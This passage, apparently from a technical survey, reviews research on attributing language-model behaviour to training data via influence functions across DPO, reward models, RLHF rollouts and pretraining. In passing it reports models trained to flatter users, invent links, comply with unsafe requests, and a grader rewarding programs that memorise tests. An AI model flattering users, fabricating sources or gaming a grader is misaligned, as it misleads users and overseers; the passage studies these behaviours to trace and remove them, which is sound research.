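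Predictions from these activation differences explained about 90% of the variation between feature groups in how the model's responses changed after DPO ($R^2 = 0.9$). For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, some of which made up only about 0.1% of the data, $R^2$ fell to 0.58. These results support using activation differences to represent what a pair teaches. However, the test prompts came from Dolci itself, which made the task easier than predicting behaviour in unfamiliar conversations. Predicting the effect of a whole dataset also does not identify which pairs caused it.

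Bhalla and colleagues also found many Dolci pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests. DPO made Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters more likely to comply with such requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* notes that the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on Tülu 3's preference dataset instead, so the problem is not confined to Dolci. According to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026), the researchers could trace this change to individual examples because the institute publishes both responses in every pair.

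Other behaviours were harder to remove. The researchers found that the pairs taught the model to flatter users who asked pseudo-profound physics questions, to invent links when asked for resources on sensitive subjects, and to write a peculiar kind of crude fan fiction. They tried several ways of preventing each behaviour during DPO and reported the best one. All the behaviours declined on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

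The fan fiction persisted after the researchers filtered out the pairs that matched its typical wording. When they searched the SFT data with a version of the same method, they found a substantially larger group of fan fiction examples. They suggest that DPO amplified something the model had already learned, helped by related pairs that the filter missed. They did not test this hypothesis by retraining without the SFT examples, but they could not have identified this possible source by ranking only the preference pairs.

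## Attributing behaviour to reward models and reinforcement learning

DPO trains the language model directly on preference pairs. In classic RLHF, a preference pair instead trains the reward model, which changes the responses that training reinforces and therefore the rollouts the language model writes in the next round. Suppose annotators once preferred a flattering reply, and the finished assistant flatters its users. The language model never trained on that comparison, so its loss has no term for it that the influence formula could reweight. The rollouts do appear in the loss, but a different reward model would have led to different ones.

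Researchers can still study each step separately. Fitting the reward model is ordinary supervised learning, and under an idealised account of reinforcement learning, a simple formula gives the effect of a reward change on the language model.

### From a comparison to the reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. With $\xi$ for its parameters, developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry loss,

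$$-\log\sigma(d), \qquad d = r_\xi(x', y^+) - r_\xi(x', y^-),$$

which is low when the accepted response gets the higher reward. The comparisons are a fixed dataset, so the damped influence formula applies. The influence of a comparison $z$ on the reward for some other response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_{r(x,y)}(z) = \sigma(-d)\,\nabla r_\xi(x,y)^\top(\mathbf{G}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\big[\nabla r_\xi(x',y^+) - \nabla r_\xi(x',y^-)\big].$$

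This score means little for a single response because the loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every reward for one prompt would leave the loss unchanged. Attribution therefore needs to measure whether a comparison raised the reward for flattery more than the reward for the alternatives.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested this link by retraining. They filtered TL;DR, a collection of human comparisons between summaries, to about 8,500 pairs by summary length. They also discarded the texts being summarised to save computation, so the reward model judged each summary without its source. They trained a LoRA on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, solved for the inverse-Hessian product iteratively, and ranked the training pairs by their average influence on the loss for 100 validation pairs.

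Removing the 10% of pairs ranked most harmful and retraining from the original checkpoint raised test accuracy by 1.5%, the largest gain found. The gain over training on all the data was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

Removing the pairs ranked most helpful had a much larger effect. Removing the top 30% lowered accuracy to about 56% with influence functions, and to chance with plain gradient similarity. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters for finding harmful pairs but not helpful ones, because removing the pairs ranked most harmful by gradient similarity did no better than removing pairs at random. But both methods ranked largely the same pairs as most harmful, so the difference in their results there seems at least as likely to be noise.

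The validation set defines what counts as harmful in this procedure. If some of its 100 labels are wrong, the method will penalise training pairs that disagree with the errors. Researchers can also choose a validation set to expose a particular fault. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that influence functions on reward models can detect complex labeller biases in preference data and guide non-expert labellers towards experts' judgements.

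### From the reward to the language model

For each prompt, RLHF looks for a policy $\pi$ (the language model, seen as a distribution over responses) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It penalises drift from the reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

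$$\pi^\star(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^\star/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^\star$. So $\pi^\star$ is the optimum. (DPO rests on the same result, solved for the reward.)

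Now change the reward by a small amount, $\epsilon\,\delta(x,y)$. The log-probability of a response is $\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + (r+\epsilon\delta)/\beta - \log Z$, and the derivative of $\log Z$ is the average of $\delta/\beta$ under the policy. Therefore

$$\left.\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log\pi^\star(y\mid x)\right|_{\epsilon=0} = \frac{\delta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^\star}[\delta(x,y')]}{\beta}.$$

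A response becomes more likely only if its reward rises by more than the average. If two responses are equally likely, $\beta = 0.5$, and the reward for the first rises by 0.1, the average reward rises by 0.05. The log-probability of the first response then rises by about $(0.1 - 0.05)/0.5 = 0.1$, which takes its probability from 0.50 to about 0.55. The exact probability is also 0.55 to two decimal places.

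The two links can now be joined, with the influence of a comparison on the reward in place of $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\log\pi^\star(y\mid x)}(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathcal{I}_{r(x,y)}(z) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^\star}\big[\mathcal{I}_{r(x,y')}(z)\big]\Big).$$

A developer can sample responses to the prompt from the finished assistant, average their reward gradients, and subtract that average from the gradient for the response in question. The subtraction cancels any constant added to all the rewards for the prompt. It also takes little compute, and the result can be used as a single query on the reward model. For a trait such as flattery, the query is the average gradient over the flattering responses minus the average over all the sampled responses.

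The same derivative also applies to a change in an automatic grader. If a faulty test suite accepts programs that only memorise the test cases, $\delta$ is the undeserved reward for those programs and zero for everything else.

### When training stops short of the optimum

The joined formula contains no rollouts from training because the optimum does not depend on what the model wrote during training. If a run ends before reaching the optimum, its result may depend on those rollouts. In the example, the log-odds of the first response have to move from 0 to 0.2. If training stops halfway, at log-odds of 0.1, the probability of that response is 0.525, and the formula overstates the effect of the reward change by a factor of two.

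Some responses get far less training than others, so the shortfall is not uniform and can change the ranking of comparisons. Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of one in a million, but its reward is high enough to make it common at the optimum. A run with 100,000 rollouts will probably never sample it. The formula would still credit the comparisons that raised its reward, even though they could not have affected training through that response.

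The derivation also treats every prompt separately, so a reward change on one prompt cannot affect the answer to another. In a network, answers to all prompts depend on shared parameters, and developers rely on behaviour generalising from the prompts used in reinforcement learning to new ones. Developers might well want to attribute behaviour to the choice of training prompts, but the formula does not include that choice.

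The size of the penalty also matters. With $\beta = 0.05$, raising one reward by 0.1 takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while the linear estimate gives an impossible 1.36. With no penalty, as in Olmo 3, the formula divides by zero. The optimum then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, so a small reward change either has no effect or changes which responses those are.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) weights rollouts much as the method for Olmo 3 does, but the standard version also divides each weight by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that the policy at each iteration then depends on the previous policy's success rate as well as on the reference model. With a fixed grader that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the weight of a correct rollout falls from about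 3 when the model succeeds 10% of the time to about 0.33 when it succeeds 90% of the time.

### The reward model as a stand-in for PPO

An early attempt at attribution for RLHF used the reward model in place of the reinforcement learning stage. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained Llama 7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They fine-tuned each model on the accepted responses (SFT), then ran either DPO or PPO (proximal policy optimisation) from that checkpoint. PPO is the usual algorithm for classic RLHF and limits how much the model can change in each round.

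On average across the models and both algorithms, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by 25%, and leakage of private information rose by 12%. Recognition of morally wrong actions improved by 31%, and toxicity barely changed. Comparing checkpoints showed that SFT accounted for most of the rise in stereotyping and most of the fall in truthfulness. The privacy leakage came mainly from PPO and DPO.

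The researchers then scored the training data separately for each stage. They used DataInf, the approximation that performed poorly in the SFT tests on Llama 2, with the cross-entropy loss for SFT and the DPO loss for DPO. For PPO, they took gradients from a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same comparisons. Each query was a pair of answers, one from before the training stage and one from after it.

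The derivation above partly supports this substitute. At the optimum, a reward change moves the log-odds between two responses by the difference between their reward changes, divided by $\beta$, and comparing a pair of answers measures that difference. But the PPO run affects the scores only through the answers in the queries. The scores don't account for which rollouts the model sampled, how long it trained, or how the changes spread between prompts, so they describe what the reward model encouraged rather than what the language model learned from it.

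The researchers report that their scores match the benchmark trends, and that most of the examples they had picked out as likely to be harmful received the scores they expected. Neither result is a strong check. Their overall score for a stage divides every example's influence by the largest one and then averages the results. If 1,000 examples each have an influence of 0.001, the stage scores 1. If one of them has an influence of 1 instead, the total influence roughly doubles, but the score falls to about 0.002. The researchers read low scores as a sign that a few examples dominate. The overall scores therefore cannot show which stage contributed most to a behaviour, and the checkpoint comparison is better evidence of that.

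### Scoring the rollouts

Attribution to rollouts can avoid the problem of a changing dataset by covering a single round of training. In each round, PPO fills a buffer with the model's rollouts and then takes several gradient steps on that buffer, so the data are fixed within the round.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores each record in the buffer by the dot product of two gradients, one from the record's PPO objective and one from a target. The main target raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. The method computes this target from the same buffer, so it needs no separate validation data.

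Most of their experiments were on games and simulated control tasks. In FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a grid, the lowest-scoring records tended to have inaccurate advantages, which are estimates of how much better an action was than the policy's average. Often a poor move had a positive advantage, or a good move had a negative one. To test the scores, the team removed records with negative scores and retrained that round from the same starting point, which consistently improved returns. Filtering in every round reduced the number of rounds needed to match ordinary training by 20 to 67%.

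Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, to write less toxic text. Dropping the rollouts with negative scores, roughly half of the total, cut running time to about a quarter. They acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning. A score describes a rollout's influence on one round of training, and the finished model might have ended up much the same without that rollout.

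Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, applied a similar method, I-PPO, to reasoning. They trained five language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, physics and questions about everyday behaviour. In each iteration the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 questions, and the reward depended only on the final answer. The score for a rollout was the dot product

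$$\text{score}(z) = \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(z,\theta)^\top\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}},\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}$ is a validation set of questions with reference solutions. A positive score means that training on the rollout should also make the reference solutions more likely. I-PPO discards the rollouts with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores.

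On GSM8K, I-PPO's share of correct answers was 5.7 to 12.6 percentage points higher than ordinary PPO's, depending on the model. Accuracy by majority vote over several answers rose less, by 1.7 to 4.2 points. Shu and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement in 36 of 45 settings, but their standard errors come from five runs of the trained model, so they appear to leave out variation between training runs. Discarding half the rollouts at random gave worse results than I-PPO, so the benefit did not come just from training on less data.

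The scores depend heavily on the validation set, which was the official validation split where one existed and otherwise a random 10% of the training data. Performance was nearly the same with three quarters of the validation set and lower with half. The researchers warn that noisy or poor solutions in the set would make the scores less accurate. Even a clean set gives I-PPO the gradient of worked solutions, which ordinary PPO does not use, and random filtering does not control for that advantage.

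The validation set also affects what a low score means. Shu and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for flawed reasoning behind correct answers. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, it flagged 27% of the negatively scored rollouts for skipping essential steps, compared with 11% of the positively scored ones. They conclude that the scores can detect unfaithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that does not lead to the answer. But one of their negative examples is a correct, easy-to-follow calculation that a shop with 14 cats, and three dogs for every two cats, has 21 dogs. Its main fault may be that it is shorter than the reference solutions, in which case the score reflects a difference in style.

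I-PPO was built for PPO because GRPO makes it harder to isolate a single rollout. In the group of four described earlier, one answer is correct and the weights are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Removing a wrong answer raises the group's average reward from 0.25 to 0.33, which changes the remaining weights to 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. Removing the correct answer leaves three rollouts with equal rewards and weights of zero, so the group stops contributing. A rollout's influence therefore includes its effect on the weights of the others, which a dot product with the rollout's own gradient does not measure.

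### Following a rollout into later rounds

A rollout can look harmful in its own training round but help in the long run. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found that some actions that steadied the craft in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, scored badly over one round but well over several. They defined influence as the change in the final model if one use of a record were removed and the rest of training repeated, including the collection of new rollouts.

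Their estimate follows the resulting parameter change, $\Delta$, through each later gradient step. With learning rate $\eta$ and $\mathbf{H}$ for the Hessian of the loss on the current batch, averaged over its records, the update is

$$\Delta \;\leftarrow\; (\mathbf{I} - \eta\mathbf{H})\,\Delta + \mathbf{B}\,\Delta_0.$$

The first term is the optimisation effect, which is how later training shrinks or amplifies the change. If $\eta\mathbf{H}$ is 0.1 in some direction, each step removes a tenth of the change in that direction, and after 32 steps only 3% is left. The second term is the sampling effect. $\Delta_0$ is the parameter change at the start of the current round, when the model wrote its rollouts, and

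$$\mathbf{B} = -\eta\;\text{average of}\;\nabla\ell(x)\,\nabla\log P(x)^\top$$

over the rollouts $x$ in the batch. Here $\ell$ is the PPO loss and $P(x)$ is the probability of collecting $x$. The parameter change makes some rollouts more likely, and their gradients then move the parameters further. This term is absent from the round in which the record was removed, because its buffer was already full.

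To test the estimate, Liu and colleagues removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records each and retrained over two rounds with fresh rollouts, using 32 runs per subset to average out random variation. They calculated the rank correlation between the measured effects and the summed scores on two simulated walking tasks. The correlation was 0.19 on Ant and 0.22 on HalfCheetah, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a single-round method. This is a clear improvement, but the scores still predict only a small part of the effect of removal.

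Leaving out the sampling effect made almost no difference on those tasks. It seemed to matter more in FrozenLake, where the team estimated the effect of removing individual records. The correlation was 0.69 when the estimates included the sampling effect and 0.46 when they did not, although the second figure has a standard error of 0.16. Liu and colleagues also derived a bound under which the sampling effect stays small relative to the optimisation effect, but it assumes that the learning rate falls steadily from round to round. They leave open the question of when the sampling effect would dominate.

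For language models, they repeated the toxicity experiment on GPT-Neo with a LoRA, tracing influence over two rounds and discarding up to 10% of the rollouts. The model reached low toxicity more than three times as fast as with standard training, and more than twice as fast as with Hu and colleagues' method at the same discard rate. The filtered training reused the original rollouts, minus the discarded ones, so the experiment shows that the scores are useful for filtering but doesn't test whether they correctly predict what would happen if the model generated new rollouts after a removal.

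### Which stages have retraining evidence

| Data scored | Where | Evidence from retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, by effect on a reward model | 1-billion-parameter model (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias) | Large effect from removing helpful pairs, no significant gain from removing harmful ones |
| Comparisons, by effect on a PPO-trained language model | Models up to 7 billion parameters (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju) | None |
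| Records within one PPO round | Games and control tasks (Hu and colleagues) | Removing negatively scored records raised returns |
| Records across PPO rounds | Games and control tasks (Liu and colleagues) | Correlations of about 0.2 on two tasks and 0.69 on a third, with fresh rollouts |
| Rollouts from a language model under PPO | GPT-Neo and five reasoning models (Hu, Liu, Shu and their colleagues) | Filtering improved training, but nobody compared the scores with the measured effects of removal |

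GRPO is missing from the table, although it is the closest of these methods to the one used for Olmo 3. Hu and colleagues list it as future work, and Shu and colleagues used it only as a baseline. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) treats the gain in expected reward over a run as a sum of contributions from individual data points. It describes data selection with influence functions as an open question for reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

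These experiments also do not test the full chain from a human comparison to an assistant's answer. A test would remove the comparisons that the joined formula ranks highest, refit the reward model and repeat the reinforcement learning with fresh rollouts. It would then compare the resulting behaviour with that of models trained after removing the same number of comparisons at random. Until someone does this, a comparison's high influence score on the reward model is a reason to suspect it, but only weak evidence that it caused the assistant's behaviour.

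## Tracing a fine-tuned model's answer back to pretraining data

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so the pretraining corpus may partly explain an assistant's answer. Influence scores computed on the pretrained model identify documents that helped that model learn to produce a response. To attribute the fine-tuned model's answer to those documents, a method also has to follow their effects through fine-tuning.

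### The naive formula

A shortcut is to take the ordinary influence formula and evaluate all of it at the fine-tuned parameters. With $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for those parameters, $\mathbf{H}_{\text{ft}}$ for the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}(z,\theta)$ for the next-token loss on a pretraining document $z$, this gives

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{naive}}(z) = -\nabla f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top\, \mathbf{H}_{\text{ft}}^{-1}\, \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}(z, \theta_{\text{ft}}).$$

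In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that this calculation is well defined only if the fine-tuned model has the same kind of output as the pretrained one. An instruction-tuned model still predicts the next token, so it has a next-token loss on any web page. If developers replace the final layer, for example to sort texts into two classes, the model no longer gives token probabilities, so the gradient of that loss does not exist. A reward model that returns a single number has the same problem.

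Even where the formula is well defined, deriving it from the fine-tuning objective shows that it predicts the effect of adding the document to the fine-tuning data with a small weight, not the effect of pretraining on it. It leaves out how the rest of the corpus limited the document's effect during pretraining and how fine-tuning then changed that effect.

### Multi-stage influence

Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, were the first to derive a formula that covers both stages. They began with models in which fine-tuning freezes the pretrained weights $W$ and trains only new parameters $\Theta$, such as a classifier on top. Fine-tuning ends where the gradient with respect to $\Theta$ is zero. If a pretraining document shifts $W$, then $\Theta$ has to shift as well to keep that gradient at zero:

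$$\frac{d\Theta}{d\epsilon} = -\,\mathbf{H}_{\Theta\Theta}^{-1}\,\mathbf{H}_{\Theta W}\,\frac{dW}{d\epsilon}.$$

$\mathbf{H}_{\Theta\Theta}$ holds the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss with respect to $\Theta$, and $\mathbf{H}_{\Theta W}$ holds the mixed derivatives with respect to $\Theta$ and $W$. The document affects the answer directly, through the frozen weights, and indirectly, through the new parameters that adapt to them. LoRA has the same structure, with the small added matrices as $\Theta$, so the formula should also apply there once damping handles LoRA's non-unique solution. Chen and colleagues tested the formula only with classifiers.

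Fine-tuning that updates all the weights is harder to handle, because the pretrained weights appear nowhere in its objective. They only set the starting point. If the fine-tuning loss had a single minimum, a complete run would reach it from any start, and pretraining would have no influence at all. A large network has many minima, and fine-tuning usually ends at one near where it began. To represent this, Chen and colleagues treat fine-tuning as if it had also penalised the distance from the pretrained parameters $\theta_{\text{pt}}$:

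$$\theta_{\text{ft}}(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathcal{J}_{\text{ft}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{pt}}(\epsilon)\|^2.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the extra weight on document $z$ during pretraining, $\mathcal{J}_{\text{ft}}$ is the average fine-tuning loss, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum,

$$\nabla\mathcal{J}_{\text{ft}}(\theta_{\text{ft}}) + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pt}}) = 0.$$

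Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ gives

$$(\mathbf{H}_{\text{ft}} + \alpha\mathbf{I})\,\frac{d\theta_{\text{ft}}}{d\epsilon} = \alpha\,\frac{d\theta_{\text{pt}}}{d\epsilon}.$$

The derivative on the right is the ordinary influence of the document on the pretrained parameters, $-\mathbf{H}_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}(z,\theta_{\text{pt}})$. Substituting it and applying the chain rule gives the multi-stage influence:

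$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\alpha\,\nabla f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top (\mathbf{H}_{\text{ft}} + \alpha\mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\mathbf{H}_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}(z,\theta_{\text{pt}}).$$

The right-hand inverse Hessian converts the document's gradient into a change in the pretrained weights. The left-hand one, multiplied by $\alpha$, converts this change into a change in the fine-tuned weights. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $c$, a fraction $\alpha/(c+\alpha)$ of the change remains after fine-tuning. As $\alpha$ grows, this fraction approaches 1 in every direction, as Ruis and colleagues assumed when they combined gradients from base and fine-tuned models.

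Developers do not normally fine-tune with this penalty. Researchers add it afterwards to link the two sets of weights mathematically. The real fine-tuned weights would solve the penalised problem only if fine-tuning stopped while its loss was still pushing the weights directly away from their starting point, with a gradient proportional to the distance they had moved. Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning makes it stop at such a point.

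### How fine-tuning can reverse a ranking

A two-parameter example shows why this step matters. Let $\alpha = 1$, and let the fine-tuning loss have curvature 3 in the first parameter and 0 in the second. Fine-tuning then preserves $1/(3+1) = 1/4$ of a pretraining effect in the first parameter and all of it in the second. During pretraining, document A moved the first parameter by 4 and document B moved the second by 2. The query weights both parameters equally.

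| | Influence before fine-tuning | Influence after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Document A | 4 | 1 |
| Document B | 2 | 2 |

A ranks first in the pretrained model, but B has twice as much influence as A on the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuning data determine the first parameter fairly closely and so override most of what A contributed, but they do not constrain the parameter that B acted on. In the shutdown case, documents that act on the same behaviour as the fine-tuning examples are the most likely to lose their influence, so the pretrained ranking may be a poor guide to the finished assistant. In a real network, the gradient of $f$ would also change during fine-tuning, which could reorder the documents further.

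However, the reversal depends on $\alpha$. Document A keeps an influence of $4\alpha/(3+\alpha)$, which is less than 2 only when $\alpha$ is below 3. With $\alpha = 6$, A keeps 2.67 and stays ahead of B. The fine-tuning run never used $\alpha$, so anyone using the formula has to choose its value, and that choice can change which document ranks first.

### Tests by removing pretraining images

Chen and colleagues checked their scores against actual retraining, using small image networks. They trained one network to tell birds from frogs and fine-tuned it on eight other kinds of image. They trained another on the handwritten digits 0 to 3 and fine-tuned it on 4 to 9. Then they removed single pretraining images, repeated both training stages, and compared the change in loss on the fine-tuning test set with the change predicted from the scores.

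With frozen weights, the correlation was 0.62 for the network trained on birds and frogs and 0.47 for the digits. Replacing the Hessians in the digits calculation with identity matrices lowered it to 0.17, so the curvature information improved the scores. With all the weights updated, which requires the distance penalty, the correlation was 0.40 on the bird and frog network. The scores therefore accounted for only about 16% of the variation in the measured effects, though the researchers call the correlation strong. Some of the unexplained variation may come from the test itself, since removing one example has a small effect and retraining is noisy.

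Removing the 10% of pretraining images with the most harmful scores raised accuracy on the fine-tuning task only slightly, from 58.15% to 58.36%. Accuracy was 58.08% after removing a random 10%.

More fine-tuning weakened the influence of pretraining. When Chen and colleagues tripled the number of fine-tuning examples and steps, the average size of the scores fell from 0.22 to 0.15. Pretraining data also had more influence when the two tasks were similar. Pretraining images of birds and frogs had an average score of 0.055 when the fine-tuning task was also birds and frogs, and 0.025 when it was cars and deer. These scores are estimates, not measured effects, but they agree with the idea that fine-tuning gradually overrides what the pretraining data contributed.

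Their one language experiment used ELMo, a 93.6-million-parameter network that predates current language models, with a classifier for the sentiment of tweets about a Republican primary debate. For a tweet about Jeb Bush's tax cuts, the most influential of 1,000 randomly chosen pretraining sentences was about Gordon Brown's recommendation on handing over security in five provinces. The connection is slight, perhaps because the sample was such a small part of the 30-million-sentence corpus.

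### Scaling up to instruction-tuned models

Bao and colleagues extended the method to language models in which fine-tuning had changed every weight. They approximate both Hessians with EK-FAC, fitting one on pretraining data with the pretrained weights and the other on fine-tuning data with the fine-tuned weights. They absorb $\alpha$ into the damping constant of the fine-tuning matrix and drop the $\alpha$ at the front of the formula, because a positive constant does not affect the ranking of pretraining documents.

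Scores that leave out the factor of $\alpha$ cannot be used to divide responsibility for an answer between pretraining and fine-tuning, because the influence of a fine-tuning example under the same penalised objective has no such factor. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, leaving it out inflates the influence of every pretraining document 10,000-fold relative to the fine-tuning examples. The scores can still rank documents within the pretraining corpus.

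To justify the distance penalty, the researchers measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights of two models. The distance was at most 8% of the size of the original weights. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the penalty would have added 0.0184 to BLOOMZ-560m's final training loss of 1.61 and 0.0047 to dolly-v2-3b's final training loss of 0.82. The penalised objective is therefore close in value to the real one.

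This is weaker support than it appears, because the formula depends on how the solution changes when its starting point changes. Penalties of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$ would both add almost nothing to the loss, but in a direction where the fine-tuning curvature is $10^{-4}$, the first preserves half of a document's effect and the second preserves about 1%.

The main test asked whether the scores could find sentences that state a fact. Bao and colleagues used BLOOMZ-560m, a version of BLOOM-560m fine-tuned on many tasks, and questions such as "Where was X born?" They took the candidate sentences from T-REx, a collection that links encyclopedia text to the facts it contains. Checking every sentence would have been too slow, so they compared the methods on a shortlist for each question, made up of:

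- the sentences known to state the fact;
- the 100 best matches from the keyword search BM25;
- 100 random sentences with the same answer;
- 100 entirely random sentences.

Bao and colleagues scored each method by the rank of the first correct sentence and the proportion of correct sentences in the top ten, averaged over three trials of 200 questions. Multi-stage influence beat every other method when the damping constant was $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-8}$. The other methods included BM25, similarity between internal representations, a plain product of the two models' gradients, and single-stage influence computed on the fine-tuned model alone. With a damping constant of $10^{-4}$, multi-stage influence, single-stage influence and the gradient product performed about equally. Bao and colleagues report these results only in a graph and acknowledge that even the best result was far from perfect retrieval.

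The result is some evidence that following both stages helps, although the amount of damping matters. The damping constant includes $\alpha$, so the method did best when the pull towards the pretrained weights was at least 100 times weaker than the one used to justify the penalty. With so little damping, the scores depend mostly on directions that the fine-tuning data hardly constrain. The test measures whether a method finds sentences with the right content, which does not establish that those sentences caused the answer. The labels that Li and colleagues used for fine-tuning data have the same limitation. Nobody checked for causation by removing the top sentences and repeating both stages. T-REx was only a stand-in for the corpus, though Bao and colleagues confirmed that BLOOM's English Wikipedia data covered 97% of the answers.

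When the same facts were asked as questions, BLOOMZ had the correct answer among its top three predictions 46% of the time, compared with 5% for BLOOM, the model before fine-tuning. When the task was to fill in the missing word of an encyclopedia sentence, the two models scored almost the same, about 26% and 25%. Fine-tuning seems to have taught BLOOMZ to use facts from pretraining to answer questions. Attributing an answer to pretraining alone would identify the source of the fact but not why the model can state it when asked.

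### The fortune cookie case

Bao and colleagues also tried the method on dolly-v2-3b, a 2.8-billion-parameter model that Databricks fine-tuned from Pythia on a small instruction dataset. To avoid scoring the whole corpus, they converted documents into embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) and calculated influence only for the documents closest to the query.

When asked where fortune cookies originated, the model answered "The fortune cookie originated in China." The most influential article from the Wikipedia part of the corpus was the one on fortune cookies. It says that the cookies are not a tradition in China, that they most likely came to the United States with Japanese immigrants, and that bakers in Kyoto made something very similar in the nineteenth century.

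The researchers present this article as relevant to an incorrect answer, and suggest that users could check whether an answer rests on reliable sources. But the filter guaranteed that every candidate would share the query's subject, so a relevant top result is weak evidence about the influence scores. The result also doesn't explain the error. The article mentions China, Chinese restaurants and cookies. These could make the whole sentence more likely while also making "Japan" more likely than "China". Subtracting the article's influence on the correct answer from its influence on the wrong one would test this.

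In a second case, they asked the model for a toxic comment about Asian people, and it produced a dehumanising one. The top document was an online dictionary's joke entry about a "Chopstick Mafia" ruining Chinese food. The entry shares a subject and an ethnic stereotype with the comment, but is much milder. A similarity filter would also tend to exclude documents that taught the model contempt for some other group, even if they had more influence on the tone of the reply. Grosse and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their searches by not preselecting documents.

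### Following the training steps

Unrolled differentiation avoids the invented penalty by following the actual training steps. Giving a document extra weight at one step shifts the parameters slightly. Each later step multiplies that shift by $\mathbf{I} - \eta\mathbf{H}$, where $\eta$ and $\mathbf{H}$ are the learning rate and Hessian at that step. Multiplying the shift by each of these matrices in turn, through the rest of pretraining and all of fine-tuning, gives the document's effect on the final weights. Liu and colleagues used the same matrix to follow a rollout's effect through later rounds of reinforcement learning.

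The exact calculation needs the model's parameters at every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, knew of no exact application to a network with more than 300,000 parameters. Their approximation, SOURCE, which Wang and colleagues later built on, replaces the changing gradient, Hessian and learning rate in each segment of training with their averages, $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$, $\bar{\mathbf{H}}$ and $\bar\eta$. For a segment of $K$ steps,

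$$\mathbf{S} = e^{-\bar\eta K \bar{\mathbf{H}}}, \qquad \mathbf{r}(z) = \big(\mathbf{I} - e^{-\bar\eta K\bar{\mathbf{H}}}\big)\,\bar{\mathbf{H}}^{-1}\,\bar{\mathbf{g}}(z).$$

The vector $\mathbf{r}(z)$, with a minus sign, is the shift that the document causes by the end of its own segment. Where the curvature $c$ is high, it is close to the document's gradient divided by $c$, as in an ordinary influence function. Where the curvature is near zero, it is the gradient times $\bar\eta K$, the learning rate added up over all the steps. The damping rule that Wang and colleagues used, $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, comes from this analysis. The matrix $\mathbf{S}$ gives the fraction of an earlier shift that survives the segment. With one segment for pretraining and one for fine-tuning, the influence of a pretraining document is

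$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top\, \mathbf{S}_{\text{ft}}\, \mathbf{r}_{\text{pt}}(z).$$

Each further stage adds another $\mathbf{S}$ to the product. The method can also treat early pretraining, late pretraining and mid-training as separate segments, so it accounts for data order, which the ordinary influence formula ignores.

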